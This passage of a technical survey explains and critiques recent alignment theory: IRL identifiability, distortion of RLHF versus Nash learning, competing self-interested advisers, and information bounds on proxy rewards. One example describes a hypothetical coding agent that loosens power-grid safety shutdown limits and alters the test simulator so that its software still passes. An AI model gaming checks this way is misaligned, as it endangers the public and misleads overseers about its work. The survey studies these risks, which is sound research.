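These are worst-case results, and one pair of rewards like A and B is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding implausible rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is not excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chan and others that tested IRL with several models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank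 as the models became more accurate.

More data can't make up for a wrong model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that certain errors shrink as 1/n even if no available reward reproduces the expert's behaviour. But those errors are measured relative to the reward that best fits the behaviour, which may not be the expert's actual reward. On the icy square, an observer who believes the ground is dry would quickly become confident that the person likes moving straight right, whether her reward is A or B.

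### Learning the model and the reward together

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward and the behavioural model used to infer it. The paper uses "planner" to mean the process that turns a reward into a policy, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, a man who keeps missing his train may want to catch it but plan badly, or he may want to miss it and plan well.

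If an agent can't rule out any reward from a person's behaviour, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward will be at least half of the largest regret possible. For any reward R and policy π, the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R, because the policy's own return cancels out. That difference is also the largest regret possible under either reward, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more.

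Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that explains a policy can be used to compute that policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Yet three absurd explanations need hardly anything more:

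- The person plans perfectly and gets a reward for doing exactly what she does.
- The person plans as badly as possible and gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does.
- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards.

An agent that optimized the first of these rewards would copy the person, which is safe but teaches it nothing about new situations, and one that optimized the second would do anything except what she does. A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish the true explanation from one in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner minimizes reward instead of maximizing it. Making both changes barely lengthens the program, but optimizing the flipped reward leads to the worst outcome by the person's own standards.

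Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe each bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs about simplicity depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

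Many biases may be efficient ways of using a limited brain, which would give independent grounds for preferring some planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that choosing planners on these grounds seems extremely hard in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Another way to choose planners is to ask people which of their own actions were mistakes, but their answers vary with culture and even with the order of the questions.

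People do infer each other's preferences, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even a weak assumption can exclude a lot. For example, assuming that people do better by their own standards than random behaviour would rules out the mirror-image explanation, that they plan as badly as possible and want the opposite of what they do. It doesn't rule out the explanation that people plan perfectly and want exactly what they do, so further assumptions are necessary. One approach starts from the noisily rational model and adjusts it to fit systematic biases. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 study by Shah and others, which learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, ran into significant practical difficulties.

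### Two ways of measuring the loss

The guarantees and the sensitivity results can both be true partly because they measure loss on different scales. Amin and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and bound the loss in the same units, while Skalse and Abate use a distance that tracks normalized regret.

If reward B is scaled down so that no reward exceeds 1, then in the square with slips on 1% of steps, a diagonal move to the right is worth 1 and straight moves are worth about 0.005 or −0.005. The assistant that moves right on dry ground gets about 0.01 less per step than the best policy. With a tolerance of 0.02, Amin and colleagues would not count this as a mistake. But 0.01 is also the full difference between the best and worst the assistant could do there, so its normalized regret is 1.

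The guarantees also depend on how well people pursue their own goals. Villin and colleagues extend their bounds to experts who do not behave quite as the model assumes, but this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. If people fall only slightly short, an imperfect behavioural model adds little error. Behaviour alone can't show whether they do, because the same actions are consistent with a person who plans perfectly and with one who plans as badly as possible. Anyone relying on these bounds therefore needs other evidence about how large people's mistakes are.

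## When people disagree: alignment measured as a ratio

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer one person's reward. A language model has many users who want different things, and RLHF fits a single reward to all their choices. If the aim is a high average utility across users, distortion measures how far a training method can fall short. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that. This ratio is meaningful only if utility has a fixed zero, so every user's utilities here lie between 0 and 1.

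### From voting to language models

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to study elections in which voters rank the candidates. A ranking shows which candidates a voter prefers but not by how much, so distortion can be large. With m candidates, the distortion of any rule that picks the winner without randomness grows at least as fast as m². If the rule picks the winner partly at random, distortion still grows at least as fast as √m.

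*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the idea to language models. In its model, each user has a utility u for each possible answer to a prompt. The probability $P(x \succ y)$ that a user picks answer x over answer y follows the Bradley–Terry model, where an answer's score is the user's utility for it multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users pick the answer with higher utility. With β = 5, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and an answer with utility 0.1 over an answer with utility 0 in 62%. The trained policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and it is compared with the best policy within the same limit.

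Users' inconsistent choices carry some useful information about the strength of their preferences, because people waver more when they care less. As β grows, choices become more consistent and this information disappears.

### How comparisons hide what people care about

Suppose that β = 5 and that just under 20% of users strongly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, while answer B is worth 0. The rest slightly prefer B, which is worth 0.1 to them, while A is worth 0. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins half of the comparisons overall. But A's average utility is 0.20, and B's is only 0.08. The comparisons would also split evenly if the two answers swapped roles, or if every user were indifferent between them.

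The strong preference is ten times as large as the weak one, but it moves the probability of a user's choice only about four times as far from 50%, by 49 percentage points instead of 12. Weak preferences therefore count about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

With only two answers, a method could pick each half of the time and keep most of the value. Suppose we add 98 more answers that every user values exactly as much as B. Every comparison is a coin flip, whichever pair a user sees, so a method can find A only by luck. Among the 100 answers, at least one has at most a 1% chance of being picked, and it may be the good one. If it is, average utility is about 0.081 and the distortion is 2.45.

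More answers and a weaker majority preference make this slightly worse. A very small preference d moves a choice by about βd/4. A full preference of 1 moves it by s − ½, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−β)) is the chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over a worthless one. The limit is the ratio of the two effects per unit of utility:

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta/4}{s-\tfrac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

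This distortion is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger β. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes a single comparison, however many users take part. The loss comes entirely from the curved relationship between an answer's utility advantage and the chance that a user picks it. If the relationship were a straight line, we could tell from win rates which answer has the highest average utility, and a distortion of 1 would be possible.

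### A method that reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others proposed, treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. Each policy gives an answer, and its payoff is the share of users who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of the comparisons, on average, against any policy within the KL limit.

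Sometimes no single answer can do this, because users may on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each user's preferences are consistent. The equilibrium policy then chooses among the three at random. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to work by Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn.

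The proof that Nash learning reaches D(β) needs one inequality, which holds for every user and every pair of answers:

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x)-\left(s-\tfrac12\right)u(y)$$

With β = 5, the right-hand side is 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y). The first coefficient is the fastest rate at which the probability of a choice can change with utility, and the second is the average rate as the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. When we average over users, with x drawn from the Nash policy and y from the best permitted policy, the left-hand side is at least 0 because the Nash policy wins at least half of the time. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times the Nash policy's. The argument doesn't depend on the KL limit or on how often each pair came up in the data, as long as users compared every pair often enough to estimate its win rate.

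### Why RLHF can do much worse

RLHF assigns each answer a single reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score, the chance that a random user prefers the answer to a randomly drawn competitor. Without a KL limit, RLHF then always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. The table compares the worst-case distortion of RLHF, for which Gölz and colleagues give upper and lower bounds, with that of Nash learning.

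| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

A KL limit can make RLHF far worse, because the policy may have to choose between two answers whose scores depend mostly on comparisons with a third. Suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users value answer B at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The reference policy gives A and B about half the time each and hardly ever gives C, so the limit restricts the policy to A and B. The average utility is 0.195 for A and 0.025 for B. Users who compare A and B directly pick A 71% of the time.

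But suppose that 99.5% of the answers drawn for comparison are C. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which A wins 3.0% of the time and B 3.1%. RLHF therefore gives B the higher reward, and the trained policy achieves about an eighth of the possible utility. Nash learning would use the direct comparisons between A and B and choose A. In a similar example with β = 10, where A is worth 0.1 to the majority and the minority is 0.05% of the population, RLHF achieves about 1/200 of the possible utility, while Nash learning is guaranteed at least a fifth. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially in β. The same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, because it leads to the same policies in this setting.

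So far, the two answers in each pair have been drawn independently. If the draws are correlated, so that some answers are mostly compared with particular other answers, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β. This may matter for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

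The exponential example relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, giving only the lower bounds in the table. The example is a good reason to compare answers the policy might give, but it is weak evidence that RLHF loses most of the achievable utility in ordinary use.

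### Worst cases and typical populations

A guarantee of 2.5 means that users lose at most 60% of the achievable utility, not that they will lose that much. The lower bound comes from a population in which the minority's strong preferences exactly balance the majority's weak ones, and even the best answer is worth only 0.2 on average.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a bound that depends on how much people disagree. Let R be how much more users would get on average if each received their own favourite answer than they get from the best single policy. With unlimited data, the loss is at most (D(β) − 1)R. If personal favourites would give 0.84 on average and the best shared policy gives 0.80, then R is 0.04, and with β = 5 the loss is at most 0.06 and the distortion at most 1.08. In the example with A and B, R is 0.08 and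 the bound is 0.12, almost exactly the loss from choosing B. The worst case therefore requires disagreement that is substantial relative to the value of the best shared answer.

They also train a single policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or people with children. The groups may overlap, and each user still makes only one comparison. With enough data, the policy has a distortion of at most D(β) in every group. Nash learning on the whole population has no such guarantee, because a policy that is good on average can be bad for a group.

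Measuring distortion requires known utilities, so the researchers used two datasets of ratings. In one, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the other, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The researchers generated comparisons from the ratings, trained policies on the comparisons without the ratings, and evaluated the policies using other people's ratings. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-served group.

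| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice (reference policy) | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The simulated users always chose whatever they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee, but the measured losses were still modest. With β = 4, the groupwise method's distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, below the guaranteed upper limit of 2.07. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but did worse than a uniform choice for the worst-served coffee group.

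These figures suggest that typical losses can be far below the worst case, but the tests were small, with at most six options. They also used a KL limit of 0.5, which kept every policy fairly close to a uniform choice and so limited how badly it could do.

### Asking each person more than once

The lower bound of D(β) applies to every method only if each user makes one comparison. Suppose that every user in the first example compares A and B three times, answering afresh each time. Each answer still wins half of all comparisons, but 24% of users pick A all three times and only 19% pick B all three times. That difference reveals that A's supporters care more. (Two repetitions would not help here, because 31% would pick A twice and 31% would pick B twice.)

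Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, turn this into a method. If a user picks A over B with probability p, the difference in utility is

$$u(A)-u(B)=\frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The chance of picking A k times in a row is p^k, so runs of identical answers give an estimate of each term. The terms shrink exponentially, so the number of repetitions needed to rank options correctly grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the method chooses the number of repetitions at random for each user, the average number stays constant. In one set of simulations, it never exceeded 2.24.

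The constants depend strongly on β. To keep the systematic error in each estimated difference below 0.05, the formula requires 8 comparisons per user when β = 1 and about 240 when β = 5. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. People would also have to choose independently each time, but someone shown the same two answers again may remember her earlier choice.

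Other kinds of data may be easier to collect. Halpern and colleagues discuss results showing that, under some conditions on the structure of the distribution of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify all of it. They also point out that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how much she cares. Such data could serve goals other than a high average, such as avoiding divisive answers. With only one comparison per person, a developer cannot distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences, and so cannot tell when an answer is divisive.

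### Competition between misaligned systems

Disagreement between AI systems can also help users. A doctor might consult several AI models, each built by a different drug company. Each model's utility is higher when the patient recovers and when the doctor prescribes its company's drug, so no model shares the doctor's aims exactly. But if each drug has one maker and every maker offers a model, the average of the models' utilities includes the same commercial bonus whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The bonus therefore doesn't affect how the average ranks the drugs, and that ranking matches the doctor's.

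Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, build a theorem on this example. Let a be the user's action, y the unknown state of the world, u the user's utility and U_i the utility of system i. They assume that some weights w_i, which are never negative and add up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

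This is a bound on uniform error for a mixture of systems, and each system alone may have a large error. The providers all fix how their systems will converse, and the user, who knows what they chose, talks to the systems and then acts. If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to her best action, then in every Nash equilibrium she loses at most 2ε compared with having that system.

To prove this, suppose one provider switched to conversing as an aligned system would. The user would then learn her best action, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities can't rise either. That average is within ε of the user's utility, up to a constant, before and after the switch. The switch can therefore gain her at most 2ε, so she was already within 2ε of her best. If ε is 0.02 on a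 scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 0.04.

Collina and colleagues also cover a market in which the user tries all the systems and then uses only the best one. She gets a similar guarantee, even if no system could have told her the best action in every case.

The researchers tested the assumption on three datasets. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, a language model with a carefully written prompt stood in for the human, and 100 rephrasings of the prompt produced 100 slightly different "AI" judges. For films, the target was the average human rating. For opinion polls, the researchers compared individual people's answers with those of existing language models. In all three, some mixture of the AI utilities matched the target substantially better than the best single one. In simulations of the market where the user picks one system, her utility was always at least what the theory predicted and sometimes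 well above it.

The ethics test was favourable because the same language model produced both the human and AI judgements from versions of one prompt, so any moral blind spot of the model would not have counted as an error. Mixing removes errors that point in different directions, but if every provider wants users to spend more time on its product, every mixture will favour that too. The theorem also requires closeness for every action and state, which a good match on a sample of scenarios doesn't establish. The theorem doesn't cover providers that coordinate, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider switching alone.

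### A single misaligned adviser

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user with only one adviser, and so no competition to rely on. The user has to guess a string of n bits and wants to get as many right as possible. The adviser, an AI system, knows the string and wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible. It commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the user knows the rule and the prior probability of each string.

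The bits are like products that are either good (1) or bad (0), and the system is like a sales assistant. A shopper wants to buy the good products and skip the bad ones, so she buys whenever a product is at least 50% likely to be good. Suppose there is one product, with a 30% chance of being good. Without the assistant, she skips it and is right 70% of the time.

The assistant's best rule is to recommend the product whenever it is good and three sevenths of the time when it is bad. A recommended product is then exactly 50% likely to be good, so she buys it. She receives a recommendation 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, and she is always right when she receives none, so she is still right 70% of the time overall. She gains nothing because she makes good and bad purchases equally often, each 30% of the time. Yachbes and Tardos prove that this holds for any number of products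 if their qualities are independent.

When the products' qualities are related, a recommendation for one can reveal something about another, and the assistant's best rule may leave the shopper better off, though only up to a limit. Suppose there are ten products, each with a 40% chance of being good, so that on her own she is right about six of them on average. Each product adds at most 2 to the combined number of her correct decisions and purchases if it is good, and at most 1 if it is bad, so the total for all ten is at most 14 on average.

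The assistant can sell 6.4 products on average by drawing a second list of qualities at random from the prior and telling her that one of the two lists is true, without saying which. Any product that is good on either list is then at least 50% likely to be good, so she buys it. With its best rule, the assistant sells at least as many on average, so she makes at most 7.6 correct decisions on average.

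In general, if she would get R₀ guesses right on her own, the assistant's best rule raises that to at most (n + R₀)/2, so it removes at most half of her mistakes. She can always get at least half right alone, so the assistant can multiply her score by at most 3/2. Yachbes and Tardos found a six-bit case in which the number of correct guesses rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of 1.26, so the largest possible factor is between 1.26 and 1.5.

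The 3/2 is an upper limit on the good such an adviser can do, whereas the greedy algorithm's 63% and the distortion bounds guarantee a minimum. In the model, the user is guaranteed only to do no worse than she would alone, because she knows the adviser's rule and can discount what it reveals. Even the upper limit assumes that when several rules are equally good for the adviser, it uses the one that is best for the user.

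The theorem about competition still wouldn't apply if we added a second assistant that wanted the shopper to buy as little as possible. Both assistants' utilities would depend only on how much she buys, so no mixture of them would distinguish a good purchase from a bad one. The drug companies' models met the theorem's condition because each model's utility was also higher if the patient recovered.

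## How much must be specified and checked?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a proxy reward of known quality, such as one within 0.01 of the true reward or one with a correlation of 0.9 with it. People have to supply the information needed to make a proxy that good and check the result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would need far more information about people's values than anyone could supply.

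### A lower bound in bits

In their model, each outcome, such as a complete history of how a power grid runs, has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward that scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an average true reward below some threshold V† that lies between two values. The first, the "contemporary value", is the best average true reward that an agent can achieve if it knows nothing about its environment or the true reward. Such an agent can do little good or harm, so this value represents the world before anyone deploys the AI. A humanoid robot with untrained controls, for example, falls over and stays on the floor. The second, the "primordial value", is the best average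 true reward that an agent can achieve if it knows its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one. This agent will rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so they expect the primordial value to be much lower.

Let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. (If outcomes differ in this respect, p is the figure for the most attainable one.) To avoid a catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

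$$\frac{1}{p}\left(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q.

The proof is easiest to follow if every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and each is safe with probability q, independently of the rest. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know in advance which. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy in effect selects one outcome from every group. If the proxy contains no information about the true reward, each selected outcome is safe with probability q. Raising that probability to V† takes at least as many bits as the expression in brackets. Bits about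 one group carry no information about the others, so the designer needs that many bits for each of the 1/p groups. Because the divergence is convex, concentrating on some groups and neglecting others can't lower the total.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the threshold is 0.5, and a given outcome has a one in a billion chance of being attainable. The expression in brackets is then 2.33 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Even then, half of the outcomes the agent brings about may be unsafe. A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need over two billion comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. But 290 megabytes is a tiny fraction of the text a language model trains on, and that text contains a good deal of information about what people value.

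The total depends much more on p than on how rare safe outcomes are. It would be less than four times as large if only one outcome in a million were safe, but a thousand times as large if each outcome were a thousand times harder to attain.

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains an electricity company's software. Its proxy counts power cuts and the results of simulated safety tests. The agent prevents power cuts by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which makes a disastrous grid failure more likely, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer who noticed this could correct the proxy, but nobody can list all such failures beforehand. The researchers suggest that describing one safe history of the system might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. However, the theorem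 counts only the bits needed to single out a safe history. That takes fewer than seven bits if 1% of histories are safe, and would take terabytes only if safe histories were almost unimaginably rare.

### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether another is. Human values don't work this way. Suppose two histories of the grid are identical except that in one of them it rains in a distant city on a certain day. Anyone who approves of one will approve of the other, but the theorem treats their rewards as unrelated. If each history records 100 such days, and each day has a 50% chance of rain, no single history has more than a 2^(−100) chance of being attainable. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ bits, nearly all of which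 concern irrelevant differences in weather.

Marklund and colleagues reply by sorting outcomes into categories, where outcomes in the same category have the same reward and rewards are independent across categories. The same bound then holds, with p now the chance that the agent can reach a given category. They argue that sorting outcomes this way may not help much, because the outcomes in a category are similar, so an agent that can't bring about one of them probably can't bring about the others.

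The rain example shows where this argument can fail. Some pattern of weather will occur, so when the weather puts one history out of reach, another in the same category may still be attainable. The details that make single histories hard to attain often matter to nobody. The bound is large only if each broad category that people care about is also hard to attain. If an agent could reach even one category, such as "the grid runs as it did last year", half of the time, the bound would fall below five bits. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work, and until someone provides one, the theorem is weak evidence about how much a real designer must specify.

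The designer in this model also has to fix the proxy before the agent learns which outcomes it can attain. In the simple case with safe and unsafe outcomes, a designer who could answer questions afterwards would need to give information about only one group, which reduces the minimum from 2.33 billion bits to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such continual feedback. The agent would have to ask before acting, which is part of what Christiano means by corrigibility.

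### A poor proxy and a weak agent

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent is weak enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some positive level of optimization pressure. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that the agent has something to choose between.

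The proof builds the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise to every outcome. Shrinking η makes the information in the proxy arbitrarily small. The agent starts by picking at random among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. As λ, the weight on the proxy relative to the penalty, increases from zero, the average true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among those policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ increases the average true reward.

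The theorem may not help much. Suppose two policies look equally good beforehand, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, so the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.01, the average true reward initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of λ. The theorem also doesn't locate the point at which more pressure becomes harmful, so developers would need another method to find it, such as an early-stopping rule.

### Agreement on many objectives

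Marklund and colleagues assume one designer with one true reward. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N agents, some human and some artificial, must communicate to agree about M objectives. Each objective scores the possible states of a task from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely, then exchange messages. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

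In the worst case, Nayebi proves, every method of communication must use at least on the order of

$$M\,N^2\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never misunderstand a message. Precision is cheap by this measure, because each tenfold reduction in ε adds the same fixed amount. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Going from 10 objectives and 100 agents to 1,000 objectives and 10,000 agents multiplies it by a million.

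The agents' starting beliefs may matter even more. For two agents and one objective with D possible states, Nayebi gives a method that takes on the order of D + 1/(εδ)² messages. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10³⁰. But an older theorem by Scott Aaronson shows that two agents who begin with the same beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000. An earlier version of Nayebi's work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), takes this theorem as its starting point. Nayebi proves that for one natural class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, agents with different starting beliefs need a number of messages at least proportional to D.

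Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives or delegate some of the choices. The theorem supports this only if the full list is enormous. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so a list of 1,000 values needs 1,000 times as much discussion as a single value, which might be manageable. The discussion becomes impractically long if the number of objectives grows as fast as the number of possible states, and nobody knows whether the number of human values grows that way. The bound also comes from specially constructed objectives and beliefs, and objectives with more in common might need less discussion.

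It's also debatable whether alignment requires agreement. Nash learning can guarantee users a fair share of the achievable average utility even if they never agree. Conversely, a group may agree to within ε on an estimate that is badly wrong.

Nayebi makes a stronger claim about rare events, that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. The supporting theorem concerns agents that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If their beliefs differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start, which is roughly half a billion for some specially constructed beliefs over just 20 states. This is a good reason to follow Nayebi's recommendation and direct human oversight at dangerous situations instead of sampling evenly. But the theorem shows only that sampling can miss rare states, not that an AI system would exploit them.

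### Many requirements instead of one reward

A long list of partial requirements may be easier to write than one reward function that covers everything. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a theory on this idea, which they call Aligned-PAC learning. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard that Balcan and Harvey's PMAC relaxes.) Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution 𝒟 of situations in which it applies, and an acceptable loss τ. A system h meets the requirement if its average loss in those situations is at most τ. The aim is to minimize the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from a population 𝒯:

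$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big]$$

Suppose a company trains self-driving cars to imitate human drivers. Predicting exactly where in a wide lane a human would drive is hard and comes up constantly, so a small improvement there lowers the average loss a lot. Hazards are so rare that a car with an even chance of hitting one may have only a slightly higher average loss. Under Aligned-PAC, the company would set one requirement for imitation in ordinary traffic and another for collisions in hazardous situations. Once the car imitates well enough, further improvement doesn't count and can't make up for collisions. The company can also give the hazard requirement as much weight as it likes, however rare hazards are.

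To find out whether success extends beyond the training requirements, developers can hold some requirements back. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation by the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds τ, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over the whole population minus the average score over the training requirements. In their simplest method, developers draw N new requirements and N training requirements at random, and try the system on k fresh examples of each. The estimated gap is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

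$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil$$

With 95% confidence, this takes 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples in all for ε = 0.1, and about 350,000 new requirements for ε = 0.01. A cleverer method needs fewer examples, but the researchers prove that in the worst case the number of new requirements must grow as 1/ε² with any method. Because the scale is squared, even an average score of 0.1 can reflect large violations. The system could exceed every threshold by 0.32, or fail a tenth of the requirements as badly as possible.

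Developers who need only a pass or fail result can specify and check less. If a system violates more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing a test of 600 randomly drawn requirements with 35 examples each. The number of requirements tested must grow in inverse proportion to the share of violations tolerated, so a tolerance of one in a million would take about six million requirements.

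Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an algorithm for training a system to meet all its training requirements at once. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of the models at random whenever someone uses the system. The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and that training always finds a model close to the best for the current weights. With 1,000 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, about 32,000 rounds are enough. Each round trains a new model, so the method isn't practical for large systems unless far fewer rounds are enough.

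A system that meets the requirements it was trained on may not meet others, and the researchers leave open how many it must train on before it will. Their tests can detect this failure only on requirements from the same population as the training ones, so they can't reveal a concern nobody thought to include. Using an AI system to write the requirements might help fill such gaps, though it could have the same blind spots as the system under test. Developers must also finalize the system before testing it. If they adjust it in response to the results, they need new requirements to test it again.

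### Choosing well without learning the whole reward

A system can sometimes choose good answers without knowing which answers are good. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that picks one of several answers produced by a reference model. Each answer is either good or bad, and for practically every prompt the reference model gives a good one with probability at least γ. The training data consist of prompts with several answers each, all correctly labelled as good or bad. If γ is 0.1, a batch of 47 answers contains a good one at least 99% of the time, and the learner must then find it.

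The obvious approach of learning which answers are good and then picking one that the learned reward rates as good can fail, as a version of one of their examples shows. Suppose the prompts ask for a safe dose of a drug, and the possible answers run from 1 to 101 milligrams. Each patient has a limit, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and every dose up to the limit is good. The reference model gives either the limit or one milligram more, with equal probability.

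A learned reward that marks each dose as safe or unsafe cannot determine a new patient's limit. When both doses are among the candidates and the learner breaks ties at random, it picks the safe one at most 50.5% of the time. Always picking the lower dose would work without any data, because the lower of the two is always safe. The learner fails because it relies on classifying each dose as safe or unsafe, which is harder than picking a safe one.

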